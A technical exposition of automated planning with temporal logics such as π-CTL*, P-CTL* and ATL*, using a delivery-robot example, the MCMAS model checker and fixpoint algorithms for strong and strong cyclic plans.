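Other goals use both kinds of quantifier to distinguish safety that depends on the plan from safety that doesn't. "Leave, idle" satisfies AπG ¬stuck, because the robot never rushes. It violates AπFG ¬EF stuck, which requires the robot to eventually reach a place from which it could not become stuck even under a different plan. No plan for the delivery domain satisfies that goal, because the robot can get from the Dock, the Hall or the Store to a place where rush is available. An owner who expects someone to change the robot's plan later would want the stronger formula.

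Fallback goals use the domain quantifier to decide which requirement applies. One of Baral and Zhao's goals, with the names of the delivery example, is:

```
AπG((EF store → EπF store) ∧ (¬EF store → AπF dock))
```

As long as the domain contains a route to the Store, the plan must keep it possible to get there. Once no such route exists, the plan must guarantee that the robot returns to the Dock. Both conditions depend on whether EF store holds in the domain. If they used EπF store instead, the first requirement would be trivially true, and a plan could trigger the fallback by not trying to reach the Store.

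In all these examples, a planner can remove the domain quantifiers before it starts planning. It finds the states in the whole domain where EF dock holds, {Dock, Hall, Store}, and gives them a new label, say returnable. AπG EF dock then becomes the ordinary CTL goal AG returnable on the execution structure. This doesn't work for every π-CTL* formula. For instance, the truth value of EF(AπG hall) depends on what the policy does in states that the robot could enter only by departing from the policy, so a planner cannot determine it before planning. The formula also makes sense only if the policy has instructions for those states. Baral and Zhao have the agent wait wherever the policy specifies nothing.

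### P-CTL*: comparing a plan with the alternatives

EF dock means that some sequence of actions and outcomes leads to the Dock, but the agent controls only the actions. For example, EF store is true in the Hall even though the action creep may fail every time. An owner may want to know whether the robot could be certain of reaching a place, but neither pair of quantifiers can express this for any plan other than the robot's own.

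Baral and Zhao (2006), in *Goal Specification, Non-determinism and Quantifying over Policies*, encounter this difficulty with the instruction to try one's best. If an agent should guarantee p wherever some policy can guarantee it, and otherwise keep p reachable, then whether a plan is acceptable depends on which other plans are available. They add that program specification has no similar requirement, since people don't, for example, ask a program to try its best to sort a list.

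Their language P-CTL* extends the state formulas of π-CTL* with two quantifiers over policies:

- EP ψ is true at a state if there is a policy π′ such that ψ is true there with π′ in place of the current policy.
- AP ψ is true at a state if ψ is true there for every such policy.

Inside EP ψ, the quantifiers Aπ and Eπ refer to the new policy, so EP AπF store means that some policy is certain to reach the Store from this state. Under a third reading of "return stays possible", AπG EP AπF dock, the robot always has a plan that is certain to get it home. In the delivery domain, the same plans satisfy this goal and AπG EF dock because exit and return never fail. If return sometimes left the robot in the Hall, EF dock would still be true there, but EP AπF dock would be false.

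The instruction to guarantee the goal wherever some policy can, and otherwise to keep a chance, becomes:

```
AπG((EP AπF store → AπF store) ∧ (¬EP AπF store → AπG EπF store))
```

No policy can guarantee reaching the Store from the Dock or the Hall, so the second half applies there. The policy "Leave, creep until in the Store, stay" satisfies it because the Store stays reachable throughout, but "Leave, rush, stay" doesn't.

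π-CTL* cannot express this goal. Suppose the owner installs a badge reader at the storeroom door, which gives the robot a new action in the Hall, badge, that always leads to the Store. The creeping plan is no longer acceptable, because the robot could now be certain of reaching the Store and the plan leaves it to chance. But the domain already had an arrow from Hall to Store, so the new action leaves R unchanged. Rπ is also unchanged, because the plan is the same. The truth value of a π-CTL* formula depends only on R, Rπ and the labels, so any formula that was true of the creeping plan before the badge reader was installed is still true of it afterwards, even though the plan no longer meets the goal. Baral and Zhao prove their result with a two-state version of this example.

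The result concerns a fixed set of labels. Whether EP ψ holds at a state doesn't depend on the plan being judged, because EP replaces that plan with another policy. A planner can therefore compute in advance the states from which some policy is certain to reach the Store, and label them "sure". The goal then becomes the ordinary CTL formula AG((sure → AF store) ∧ (¬sure → AG EF store)). The label distinguishes the two domains, since Hall is labelled "sure" only when the robot has a badge. Computing the label requires running a strong planning algorithm, which takes the place of the policy quantifier.

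For the same reason, a useful goal can't begin with EP. Baral and Zhao point out that the truth of such a formula doesn't depend on the plan being evaluated. EP AπF store describes what is possible from a state, so if it is true, every plan satisfies it, including one that does nothing.

The goal also applies after the robot reaches the Store. If the robot has a badge, goes to the Store, exits and then idles in the Hall, it violates the goal, because it could be certain of getting back to the Store but doesn't go. An owner who wants only one visit would have to write the formula with a weak until, as in the definition of strong cyclic plans.

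### When trying one's best means taking a risk

The two-part goal asks too much of some domains. Suppose the robot has no badge and its creep action is disabled, so that rush is the only way into the Store. No policy can guarantee the Store, and none can keep it reachable at every point, so no plan satisfies the goal. Baral and Zhao's formal version of "try your best" has three parts, one for each grade of plan:

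```
AπG( (EP AπF store     → AπF store)
   ∧ (EP AπG EπF store → AπG EπF store)
   ∧ (EP EπF store     → EπF store) )
```

At every point, the plan must achieve the best grade available there. Baral and Zhao test the goal on a five-state domain in which the agent's first useful action may lead to a dead end. Of the five policies they compare, only the one that makes the best choice in every state satisfies the goal. They also show that combining or negating the goal's three parts can pick out other sets of policies, such as the two that take a guarantee whenever one becomes available but differ elsewhere.

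In the delivery domain without creep, this goal accepts "leave, rush, stay" and rejects "leave, idle". Some policy has a chance of reaching the Store, so the robot must take that chance even though it may get stuck permanently. An owner who would rather have an idle robot than a stuck one might add AπG ¬stuck to the goal, but the combination has no plan, because the third part still compares the robot's plan with policies that rush. She has to put the restriction inside the policy quantifiers. The third part, for example, becomes EP(AπG ¬stuck ∧ EπF store) → EπF store. With the same change to the other two parts, the robot only has to do as well as the best policy that never risks getting stuck, so idling is acceptable.

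Baral and Zhao see it as an advantage that such goals adapt to the domain. If p is impossible to reach, an agent that gives up has still tried its best. But this also makes the goals depend on the model being complete. If the designer forgets to list badge among the robot's actions, the creeping plan passes the check, even though a better plan exists in reality. Such an omission doesn't affect AF store, because whether a plan satisfies it doesn't depend on actions the plan never uses.

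### Which policies count as alternatives

A quantifier over policies also needs a definition of "policy". In P-CTL* a policy maps states to actions. Zhao defines a variant, Pσ-CTL*, in which a policy maps the whole history of states to an action. The delivery example shows that the choice between these definitions can change which plans satisfy a goal. The goal is AπG(EP φ → φ), "keep both places reachable if you can", where φ is AπG(EπF store ∧ EπF dock), which says that the plan keeps both places reachable.

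No plan without memory satisfies φ from the Dock or the Hall. In P-CTL*, EP φ is therefore false in both, and "leave, idle" satisfies the goal, because the goal requires the robot to keep both places reachable only if some policy can do so. In Pσ-CTL*, the policies include the two-context plan, so EP φ is true in the Dock and "leave, idle" violates the same goal. Enlarging the class of policies has made an acceptable plan unacceptable.

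This can't happen in π-CTL*. If a memoryless policy satisfies a π-CTL* formula, it still satisfies the formula when Zhao also allows history-dependent policies, because the formula refers only to the policy being judged. For goals that compare policies, Zhao suggests treating the class of available policies as part of the problem, along with the initial state and the domain. Two agents with different abilities could then receive the same goal, and it would require more of the more capable one.

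### Computational cost

Zhao distinguishes checking a given policy from determining whether any suitable policy exists. Checking a policy against a π-CTL* goal is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Checking a CTL* formula on a Kripke structure has the same complexity. Zhao's algorithm runs the CTL* algorithm on two graphs at once, one of the whole domain and one of the part the policy uses. It evaluates subformulas from the inside out, using the first graph for A and E and the second for Aπ and Eπ.

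Finding out whether a policy exists is EXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time in every case. This result applies to domains described by actions with preconditions and effects, where a short description can stand for exponentially many states. Zhao proves it by translating a two-player game into a planning problem. The players take turns, and each may flip one of their own Boolean variables or pass. Whoever first makes a given formula f true wins. The first player's moves become the agent's actions, and the second player's moves become the possible outcomes of a single non-deterministic action. If turn is true whenever it is the agent's turn, the goal is:

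```
Aπ(¬(turn ∧ f) U (¬turn ∧ f))
```

On every execution, a move by the agent must make f true before a move by the opponent does. A policy for this goal is a winning strategy, and deciding whether the first player has one is known to require exponential time.

The formula in the proof has a single policy quantifier directly in front of a single U. On the plan's execution structure it is a CTL formula, so the hardness does not come from the additional quantifiers and affects planners even for quite simple goals. The hardness carries over to P-CTL*, which contains π-CTL*. The policy quantifiers do make checking harder, because EP ψ is true exactly where a policy for ψ exists. Checking even one given policy against a P-CTL* goal may therefore involve solving a planning problem.

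### ATL* and Strategy Logic

Logicians who study games have developed similar quantifiers. In the alternating-time logic ATL*, the formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ means that the players in the group C have strategies that ensure φ whatever the other players do. If the environment is a second player who chooses the outcomes of actions, ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F store corresponds to EP AπF store. ⟨⟨robot, environment⟩⟩F store corresponds to EF store, because the two players together can bring about any path in the domain. Zhao describes how to split each non-deterministic action into a choice by the agent and a choice by the environment, but argues that ATL* doesn't distinguish the paths of the agent's own policy from all the others. In the nested formula ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩G⟨⟨robot, environment⟩⟩F store, for example, the inner quantifier lets the robot drop its first strategy and choose a new one. Idling in the Hall is therefore enough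 to make the formula true, so it doesn't express that some plan satisfies AG EF store. Strategy Logic, which dates from 2007, avoids this problem by using variables for strategies. A formula can assign a strategy x to the robot and then require that, at every later point, the environment could choose outcomes that take the robot to the Store while it still follows x. It can also compare several strategies by name. Strategy Logic is more expressive than ATL*, but model checking can take much longer. The worst case for ATL* is doubly exponential time, while for full Strategy Logic no tower of exponentials of fixed height is an upper bound.

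## Reading a plan off a model checker's witness

The simplest way to plan with a model checker is to look for an execution of the domain that meets the goal. If one exists, the checker can return it as a witness, and the actions along the witness are the plan. Akintunde built his tool on this idea in a student project supervised by Alessio Lomuscio, one of the developers of the model checker MCMAS. He wanted to build the first planner for CTL* goals and make it work for agents with incomplete information, but the finished tool prints plans only for existential goals, and only when every action has a single outcome and the agent starts in a known state.

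### From PDDL to an interpreted system

The tool takes input in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), the standard language of the International Planning Competition. A PDDL domain file lists the predicates and actions, and a problem file lists the objects, the goal, and the facts that are true at the start. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. All other facts stay the same.

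In Akintunde's smallest example, a standard one, someone wants to surprise a sleeping partner with dinner and a wrapped present, and also has to get rid of the garbage.

| Action | Precondition | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| cook | clean | dinner | |
| wrap | quiet | present | |
| carry | garbage | | garbage, clean |
| dolly | garbage | | garbage, quiet |

At the start, garbage, clean and quiet are true. The goal is dinner ∧ present ∧ ¬garbage. Carrying the garbage out by hand dirties the cook's hands, and wheeling it out on a dolly makes noise. The cook therefore cannot make dinner after carry or wrap the present after dolly.

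A state is the set of facts that are true in it. An action with preconditions pre, positive effects pos and negative effects neg is possible in state s if pre ⊆ s, and it leads to (s \ neg) ∪ pos. Five facts give 32 possible states, but only 12 can arise, because the garbage is still there, carried out or wheeled out, and each case allows four combinations of dinner and present.

Most PDDL actions have parameters, which the compiler must replace with concrete objects, a step called grounding. In the Gripper domain, from the 1998 planning competition, a robot with two grippers has to move all the balls from room A to room B. The action pick takes a ball, a room and a gripper as parameters. With four balls there are eight objects, and if the compiler tries every ordered choice of three different objects, it produces 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 versions of pick. Most are nonsense, such as picking up a room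 with a ball, and no reachable state allows them. If the PDDL file gives each object a type, the compiler only combines balls with rooms and grippers, which produces 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions.

The compiler's output is a program in ISPL, the input language of MCMAS, an open-source symbolic model checker for systems of several agents. An ISPL program describes an interpreted system. In such a system each agent has local states, actions, a protocol that lists the actions it may take in each local state, and an evolution function that determines its next local state from the current one and all the agents' actions. A special agent, the environment, holds whatever the others share. Akintunde stores all the facts in the environment, where the acting agent can read them. Preconditions become the protocol and effects become the evolution function. Without declarations and punctuation, the dinner domain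 looks roughly like this:

```
Agent Environment
  Evolution:
    dinner=true                     if Performer.Action=cook
    present=true                    if Performer.Action=wrap
    garbage=false and clean=false   if Performer.Action=carry
    garbage=false and quiet=false   if Performer.Action=dolly

Agent Performer
  Protocol:
    clean=true     : {cook}
    quiet=true     : {wrap}
    garbage=true   : {carry, dolly}

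Formulae
  EF goal
```

The manual for MCMAS specifies that a local state doesn't change if no line of the evolution function applies, just as facts that an action doesn't mention stay the same in PDDL. If the protocol allows several actions, the checker considers all of them. In the initial state of the dinner domain, it considers all four actions.

### Why the two models agree

A plan for the ISPL program is useful only if it also works in the original problem. Akintunde argues that it does by proving that the two models are bisimilar. Two Kripke structures are bisimilar if there is a relation B between their states such that:

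- B links their initial states;
- linked states have the same labels;
- if one of two linked states has a successor, the other has a successor linked to it, and this holds in both directions.

The relation B links each set of facts in the planning domain to the same set in the interpreted system. The protocol allows an action exactly when its preconditions hold, and the evolution function adds and removes the same facts as the action's effects. Every step in one model therefore has a counterpart in the other. Bisimilar structures satisfy the same CTL* formulas, so the checker's answer for any CTL* goal also applies to the planning problem.

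The proof covers actions and predicates with parameters, but not typed objects, partial observability or several agents. With two robots, the compiled model allowed both to pick up the same block at once. The proof also assumes that each action leads to exactly one next state. It covers the translation but not the compiler's code, which Akintunde tested with unit tests and by comparing its plans with those of existing planners.

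### Checking a CTL* formula

MCMAS supports CTL and operators for agents' knowledge and strategies. For CTL\* goals, Akintunde used an extension that he calls both MCMAS\* and MCMAS-Dynamic. In *MCMAS-Dynamic*, Kong (2016) had developed algorithms for linear dynamic logic, which describes single executions like LTL but is more expressive. In *Symbolic Model Checking Multi-Agent Systems against CTL\*K Specifications*, Kong and Lomuscio (2017) then gave an algorithm for CTL\*K, which adds knowledge operators to CTL\*.

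Their algorithm rewrites each A φ as ¬E ¬φ and then processes the innermost quantifiers first. It takes a subformula E φ in which φ contains no quantifiers, finds the states where E φ holds, gives them a new label, and replaces the subformula with that label. It repeats these steps until no quantifiers remain. The replacement works because whether E φ holds depends only on the current state. Each round is an LTL problem of finding the states from which at least one path satisfies φ.

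The same procedure can check the shuttle goal, A(FG hall ∨ (GF store ∧ GF dock)) ∧ AG EF store, on the execution structure of the two-context plan. This structure has four nodes: the Dock, the Hall on the way out, the Store, and the Hall on the way back.

1. EF store holds at all four nodes, so the checker labels them all r.
2. AG EF store is now AG r, or ¬EF ¬r. Every node has the label r, so EF ¬r holds nowhere and AG r holds everywhere.
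3. The first half of the goal becomes ¬E(GF ¬hall ∧ (FG ¬store ∨ FG ¬dock)). The checker looks for a path that is outside the Hall infinitely often but from some point on never visits the Store, or never visits the Dock. No path fits, because every path either stays in the Hall forever from some point on or keeps visiting both places, so the first half holds.

Step 3 is easy to do by eye on four nodes, but a symbolic checker uses a construction called a tableau. It adds Boolean variables to the model that record which parts of φ the rest of the path is supposed to satisfy, and it keeps only the transitions that respect these records. For example, if F store is recorded, then either the robot is in the Store now or F store must be recorded in the next state. This rule alone would allow a path that records F store forever and never reaches the Store, so the checker adds a fairness constraint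 that, infinitely often, either the robot is in the Store or F store is not recorded. E φ holds at a state if the enlarged model has a copy of that state where φ is recorded and from which some infinite path meets all the fairness constraints. Finding such paths is a CTL problem with fairness, so a CTL checker can do this step.

Each additional variable may double the size of the model. Kong and Lomuscio prove that their algorithm's running time is polynomial in the number of states and exponential only in the length of the formula. This usually suits planning, since goals tend to be short and domains large.

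They measured how the larger logic affects running time on the dining cryptographers protocol, in which a group of diners find out whether one of them paid for the meal without learning who. They checked the same property, which doesn't need CTL*, with the original MCMAS and with their extension. With 25 cryptographers, the original took 0.85 seconds to find the states that satisfy the formula and the extension took 3.04, but computing the reachable states took 38 seconds. With 50 cryptographers, the model had about 2 × 10³² reachable states, and the extension finished in under 13 minutes. The original crashed with 30 or more cryptographers because the formula was too large for it.

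Kong and Lomuscio also tested a property that neither CTL nor LTL can express, even with knowledge operators: if nobody else knows that a certain cryptographer paid, she can both obey and break the protocol infinitely often without anyone finding out. Their tool checked this for 50 cryptographers in about 17 minutes. MCK, the other tool they tested that supported full CTL\*K, needed almost three minutes for three cryptographers and hadn't finished after six hours with four.

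### The plans and how long they took

For the dinner domain, the tool printed "cook, wrap, dolly" after 0.006 seconds. Akintunde changed the model checker only by adding a routine that follows the witness and prints the action behind each transition. A goal with n nested EX operators has to be true after exactly n steps, and the tool meets such goals by padding the plan with useless repetitions, as in "cook, cook, carry, wrap, wrap".

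A plan can also be infinite. If a finite model has an infinite witness, it has one that ends in a loop, so the checker can return it in finite form. For E FG goal, the tool returned "cook, cook, wrap, dolly" followed by cook forever. This formula is equivalent to the CTL formula EF EG goal, so the original MCMAS could have checked it. Akintunde presents it as one that neither CTL nor LTL can express, which is wrong about CTL. In the dinner domain even EF goal would have been enough, since no action uncooks the dinner, unwraps the present or brings the garbage back.

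When no plan exists, the checker can prove it. Akintunde tried the Gripper goal E((free(left) ∧ free(right)) U goal), which requires the balls to get to room B while both grippers stay empty. The checker found this formula false in 0.274 seconds.

For a goal that does lie outside CTL, he used E GF(goal ∧ EX ¬goal), although his English paraphrase doesn't match the formula. The formula requires an execution that infinitely often reaches a state where the goal is true and some next action would make it false.

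| Domain | Goal | Reachable states | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper, 4 balls | EF goal | 256 | 0.231 |
| Gripper, 4 balls | E GF(goal ∧ EX ¬goal) | 256 | 0.255 |
| Gripper, 18 balls | EF goal | about 50 million | 63.78 |
| Gripper, 18 balls | E GF(goal ∧ EX ¬goal) | about 50 million | 61.1 |
| Gripper, 4 balls, no types | EF goal | 256 | 60.5 |
| Wumpus world, no types | EF goal | 126 | 5,515 |
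| Blocks world, 4 blocks | EF goal | 125 | 0.245 |
| Blocks world, 6 blocks | EF goal | 7,057 | 22.6 |
| Blocks world, 8 blocks | EF goal | 695,417 | 11,071 |

The figure of 50 million comes from counting the ways to distribute 18 balls over two rooms and two grippers, with the robot in either room. The same count gives 256 for four balls, which matches the number the tool reported.

The CTL* goal took about as long as plain reachability at every size, and Akintunde concludes that the additional expressive power doesn't significantly increase running time. The cryptographer measurements suggest that this is because the checker spends most of its time working out which states are reachable, which it has to do for any goal. But he timed only one CTL* formula, which was short. A long formula could still take much more time, because the tableau grows exponentially with the formula's length.

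The number of reachable states is a poor guide to running time. Both Gripper encodings have 256 reachable states, but the checker took 0.28 seconds on the typed encoding and 60.5 seconds on the untyped one. The untyped encoding makes the checker handle hundreds of actions that can never happen. In the Wumpus world, where a hero fetches gold from a cave with pits and a monster, there were only 126 states, but the checker took an hour and a half to find a five-action plan.

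Types don't solve the problem in the blocks world, where the robot has to stack blocks into a tower in a fixed order. Planning for eight blocks took over three hours and used nine times as much memory for decision diagrams as the Gripper problem with 18 balls, although the Gripper problem has about 70 times as many states. This is probably because one ball's position barely restricts where the others can be, so a small diagram can describe all the combinations. Blocks constrain one another much more, since two blocks can't both rest directly on a third.

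### When a witness is not a plan

In the delivery example, the witness Dock, Hall, Store may yield the plan "leave, rush", which can get the robot stuck. It may also yield "leave, creep", which is safer but has no step for the robot to take if creep fails. In a non-deterministic domain, a witness shows what happens if every action turns out as hoped, so it establishes only that a weak plan exists.

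CTL doesn't distinguish between the actions that cause a transition, so *A logic-based agent that plans for extended reachability goals* concludes that it is inadequate for defining plan synthesis. With α-CTL, a planner can produce a plan as a side effect of model checking. Viviane Bonadia dos Santos and three colleagues developed PACTL-XR, a recent planner that also uses α-CTL. In *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals based on alpha-CTL*, they report that it outperforms state-of-the-art planners in some domains.

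Uncertainty about the initial state causes a similar problem. Akintunde's compiler accepts a Gripper problem in which the fourth ball may start in either room. The model checker tests whether the goal formula holds in every initial state, but it doesn't generate a witness, so the tool prints no plan. A positive answer shows only that a suitable execution starts from each initial state, and these executions may need different actions. A robot that can't see where the ball is needs one sequence of actions that works in both cases.

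Goals that begin with A produce no witness either, since no single execution can show that something is true of all executions. They are also the wrong formulas to check, because the tool evaluates goals on the whole domain. For instance, AF goal is false in the dinner domain because one could go on cooking forever. If AF goal is true in a domain, every execution reaches the goal, so the agent doesn't need a plan.

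Restricting actions to deterministic ones removes much of the reason for using CTL*. If every action has one outcome and the initial state is known, a plan has exactly one execution. "On all executions" and "on some execution" then mean the same thing, so deleting every quantifier from a goal about the plan leaves an LTL goal with the same truth value. Branching time matters for plans with several executions, and no single witness can represent such a plan.

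Inner quantifiers have a meaning of their own in Akintunde's tool only because they range over the domain and not over the plan. Suppose the Gripper robot takes all the balls to room B and then drives back and forth between the rooms forever with empty grippers. This plan satisfies E GF(goal ∧ EX ¬goal), because whenever the robot is in room B it could pick up a ball, although it never does. If the inner EX referred to the plan's own execution, the robot would have to undo its work repeatedly.

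### Checking one policy at a time

Akintunde got a positive answer for one universal goal by using an MCMAS option for uniform strategies. A strategy is uniform if the agent takes the same action whenever it is in the same local state. With this option, the checker fixes one action for each local state, removes the other actions and checks the formula on the remaining model. If the agent can observe the whole state, that model is the execution structure of a plan without memory.

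He tried this on a robot that has to get from a store to another room in a five-room building. The robot has a choice of two directions in three of the rooms, three directions in another, and only one in the last, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 1 = 24 policies. AF goal is false on the unrestricted domain because the robot can wander forever without reaching the goal room. AF goal was true under the first strategy the checker reported. The output doesn't include the policy, but it gives the number of reachable states as five. If that number refers to the restricted model, it identifies the policy, since only one of the 24 takes the robot through all five rooms.

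All the actions in this domain are deterministic, so an ordinary witness for EF goal would also have been a plan. The method could in principle handle uncertain outcomes too, as long as the checker fixes only the agent's choices and leaves the environment's open. Any policy that made AF goal true would then be a strong plan.

The obstacle is the number of policies, which is the product of the number of actions available in each state. With three actions in each of 20 states, there are about 3.5 billion policies. The delivery domain has only eight, because the robot has four options in the Hall, two in the Store and one in each of the other states. None of the eight meets the shuttle goal, because the plan that meets it needs a second context.

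## Building a policy for a CTL goal

A planner can work backwards from the goal, choosing acceptable actions state by state, instead of trying out whole policies. It then uses the results for each state to evaluate the states that lead there.

### Two backward steps

Suppose Y is a set of states from which the planner already knows how to succeed. Nau (2012), in *Planning Based on Model Checking*, builds his algorithms on two operations that look for actions leading into Y:

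- The weak preimage of Y contains every pair (s, a) such that action a, taken in state s, has at least one possible outcome in Y.
- The strong preimage of Y contains every pair (s, a) such that all possible outcomes of a in s are in Y.

To find a weak plan to the Store, the planner starts with Y = {Store} and repeatedly applies the weak preimage. This adds the same states that a model checker adds for EF store, but the planner also records the actions. It records (Hall, rush) and (Hall, creep) first, then (Dock, leave). Dock is now in Y, so a weak plan exists. The planner can pick either action for the Hall, so it may return the plan that rushes.

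A search for a strong plan uses the strong preimage and stops at once. Rush may lead to Stuck, and creep may leave the robot in the Hall, so neither has all its outcomes in {Store}. The strong preimage contains only (Store, stay), which adds no new state. Since Dock is not in Y, no strong plan exists.

The strong search makes more progress if the robot only has to go home. The strong preimage of {Dock} contains (Hall, return), so Hall joins Y. The next round finds (Store, exit), because exit always leads to the Hall. It also finds (Hall, idle), because idling keeps the robot in the Hall, which is now in Y. The planner has to discard this pair, or the robot might idle forever in the Hall when it could go home. Nau's algorithm therefore accepts new pairs only for states it hasn't yet solved.

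A state that joins Y in round n of a strong search is at most n steps from the goal, whatever outcomes the actions have. The plan therefore minimizes the worst-case number of steps, which is the sense in which the 1998 strong planner of Cimatti and colleagues returns optimal plans.

Counting worst-case steps is also why this search can't find strong cyclic plans. Nebel and Mattmüller (2014), in *AI Planning*, give the example of breaking a coconut. Each blow may fail to crack it, so there is no upper limit on the number of blows needed. In the worst case, the intact coconut is infinitely far from the goal, and so is a robot that creeps in the Hall.

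### Strong cyclic plans by elimination

To find a strong cyclic plan, Nau's algorithm starts with every pair of a state and an available action, and deletes the bad ones. In each round it makes two checks:

1. It deletes a pair if one of the action's outcomes is neither a goal state nor a state for which some pair remains.
2. It deletes all the pairs of a state if the remaining pairs offer no route from there to the goal.

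With the Store as the goal, the search takes three rounds.

| Round | Deleted | Reason | Left for Dock and Hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (Stuck, stay) | no route to the Store | leave; rush, creep, idle, return |
| 2 | (Hall, rush) | may lead to Stuck | leave; creep, idle, return |
| 3 | nothing | | leave; creep, idle, return |

Dock, Hall and Store remain, so a strong cyclic plan exists. The actions idle and return also remain, because the second check requires only that the Hall have some route to the Store, and creep provides one. A plan that chose idle would never reach the Store. The algorithm therefore ends with one more backward search from the Store, which keeps an action only if it gives a state its first route to the Store. The resulting plan uses creep in the Hall and leave at the Dock.

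Both kinds of search repeat a step until it changes nothing, and the set they end with is called a fixpoint. Starting from nothing and adding states gives the least fixpoint, with the symbol μ. Starting from everything and removing states gives the greatest fixpoint, with the symbol ν. If G is the set of goal states, the states with a strong plan and the states with a strong cyclic plan are:

```
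strong          μY. (G ∪ {s : some action in s has all its outcomes in Y})

strong cyclic   νZ. μY. (G ∪ {s : some action in s has all its outcomes in Z
                                  and at least one outcome in Y})
```

In the strong cyclic formula, Z contains the states the planner has not ruled out as unsafe, and Y contains those from which it has found a route to the goal through states in Z. Each time Z shrinks, the planner has to compute Y again, because the old routes may have used an action that is no longer safe. Nebel and Mattmüller call this the nested fixpoint algorithm. It always stops, since Z can only shrink and the domain is finite. Cimatti and colleagues proved their algorithms for all three grades correct and complete, meaning that every plan they return has the required grade and that they find such a plan whenever one exists.

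A least fixpoint suits "eventually" and "until" because it includes a state only if the planner can trace it back to the goal in finitely many rounds. A greatest fixpoint suits "always" and "weak until" because it keeps a state unless the planner finds a reason to remove it.

### Contexts from the goal itself

These searches assign one action to each state, so they can't produce a plan in which the robot sometimes returns from the Hall and sometimes creeps. Such a plan needs contexts, and a planner has to work out how many and what each one is for. In *Symbolic techniques for planning with extended goals in non-deterministic domains*, Pistore, Bettin and Traverso (2001) derive the contexts from the goal. Their algorithm, which they implemented in MBP, first turns the goal into a small graph called a control automaton. It then finds the states from which the robot can succeed in each context,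 and extracts a plan from the result.

The construction begins by splitting the goal into what must hold now and what must hold next:

```
AF p       =  p ∨ AX AF p
EF p       =  p ∨ EX EF p
AG p       =  p ∧ AX AG p
A(p U q)   =  q ∨ (p ∧ AX A(p U q))
A(p W q)   =  q ∨ (p ∧ AX A(p W q))
```

For example, AF p holds if p is true now or if AF p holds after every outcome of the next action. The algorithm splits a goal this way and multiplies out the result to get a list of alternative cases. Each case consists of a condition on the current state, goals that every next state must satisfy, and goals that at least one next state must satisfy.

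The goals that a next state inherits form a context. Pistore and colleagues store each context as an ordered list of subgoals, then split those subgoals to find which contexts can follow. The algorithm repeats this until no new lists appear. This step does not use the domain, so the same control automaton would work for a robot in a different building.

The last two lines of the listing have the same form, but A(p U q) requires q to happen, whereas under A(p W q) the plan may postpone q forever. Pistore and colleagues therefore mark some contexts "red", meaning that every execution must eventually leave them. These are the contexts in which the plan still has to complete an "until" or an "eventually", rather than only maintain a condition.

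### AF store by hand

The goal AF store has two contexts: "seek", in which the robot still has to get to the Store, and "done", in which the list of subgoals is empty. If the robot is in the Store while in "seek", every next state gets the context "done". Otherwise every next state stays in "seek". The robot never goes back from "done" to "seek". "Seek" is red because an execution that stays there forever never reaches the Store.

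For each context, the planner now computes the set of states from which the robot can succeed. For "done", this is a greatest fixpoint computation. The planner starts with all four states and looks for any with no action leading back into the set. There are none, so all four remain. Stuck is included because a robot in the "done" context has nothing left to do.

The algorithm computes a least fixpoint for "seek", starting with the empty set. In the first round it adds Store, where the robot can stay and pass to "done". In the second round it looks for states with an action whose outcomes are all in {Store} and finds no new ones, so the set for "seek" is {Store}. The plan would have to start in Dock and in "seek", but Dock is not in this set, so the algorithm reports that no plan exists, as the strong search did.

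If "seek" were not red, the planner would compute a greatest fixpoint for it too and would keep all four states. The robot could then stay in "seek" forever by idling, and the planner would accept "leave, idle" as a way of reaching the Store.

If the owner installs the badge reader, the robot gains an action that always leads from Hall to Store. The second round then adds Hall, and the third adds Dock. To extract the plan, the planner records the action that brought each state into the set, which gives "leave, badge". It also records which context each outcome leads to.

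### How EF goals divide the outcomes

The goal AG EF store shows how greatest and least fixpoints interact. Splitting it gives two cases, and in both, every next state inherits AG EF store. If the robot is not in the Store, at least one next state must also inherit EF store.

The control automaton again has two contexts. "Keep" contains only AG EF store. "Route" also contains EF store and is red, because an execution in this context must eventually reach the store. When the robot creeps in the Hall, the outcome Store can get the context "route" and the outcome Hall the context "keep". A plan can meet a requirement about only some of its executions because different outcomes of one action can have different obligations.

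The sets for the two contexts depend on each other:

1. The planner starts with all four states in "keep".
2. It computes "route" from the Store backwards and gets Store, Hall and Dock. At this point rush still counts as a way from the Hall, because its other outcome, Stuck, is in "keep".
3. It goes back to "keep" and removes Stuck, which has no action leading to a state in "route".
4. It computes "route" again. Rush no longer counts, since Stuck is not in "keep", but creep does, so the set is the same as before.

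Nothing changes after that, so both contexts end with the set {Dock, Hall, Store}. The planner has made the same deletions as the strong cyclic search. The general algorithm needed no special rule for strong cyclic plans, because nesting EF inside AG produced the nested fixpoints.

### Why the subgoals need an order

Now suppose the robot has a badge and its owner wants it to visit both the Store and the Dock again and again, whatever happens. The goal is AG(AF store ∧ AF dock). Each AF creates an obligation, and as soon as the robot meets one, AG creates it again.

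A robot that drives back and forth between Dock and Hall violates this goal, since it never reaches the Store. But if contexts were unordered sets of subgoals, the red marks would not rule this out. The set would lose AF dock each time the robot is in Dock and regain it in the Hall. The robot would therefore alternate between a context with AF dock and one without it, and never stay in either permanently. Both contexts would contain AF store, but nothing would force the robot to satisfy it.

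The order of the list solves this problem by giving the subgoals priorities. An unmet AF at the head of the list stays there until the robot achieves it, and a renewed one goes to the back. The plan must not keep the same AF at the head forever. While AF store is at the head, only a visit to the Store can remove it, and AF dock then moves up. The robot may pass through the Dock on its way, but it must still go to the Store.

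When AF store is at the head, a least fixpoint starting from the Store adds the Hall with the action badge and the Dock with the action leave. When AF dock is at the head, one starting from the Dock adds the Hall with the action return and the Store with the action exit. The planner in effect derives the two contexts "towards Store" and "towards Dock", although its input did not specify that the robot would need them.

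Ordered lists can make the control automaton large. With five such recurring errands, all five could be pending in up to 5! = 120 different orders. The size of the domain matters less than one might expect, because MBP stores the set of states for each context as a binary decision diagram and computes preimages for the whole set at once. Pistore and Traverso proved that the algorithm for extended goals in their paper of the same year is correct and complete, so for CTL goals too, if the algorithm finds no plan, none exists.

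### What MBP could solve

Large state spaces were one of the main obstacles to using planners for extended goals in practice. Pistore and colleagues found in experiments that MBP could handle large domains and goals of some complexity.

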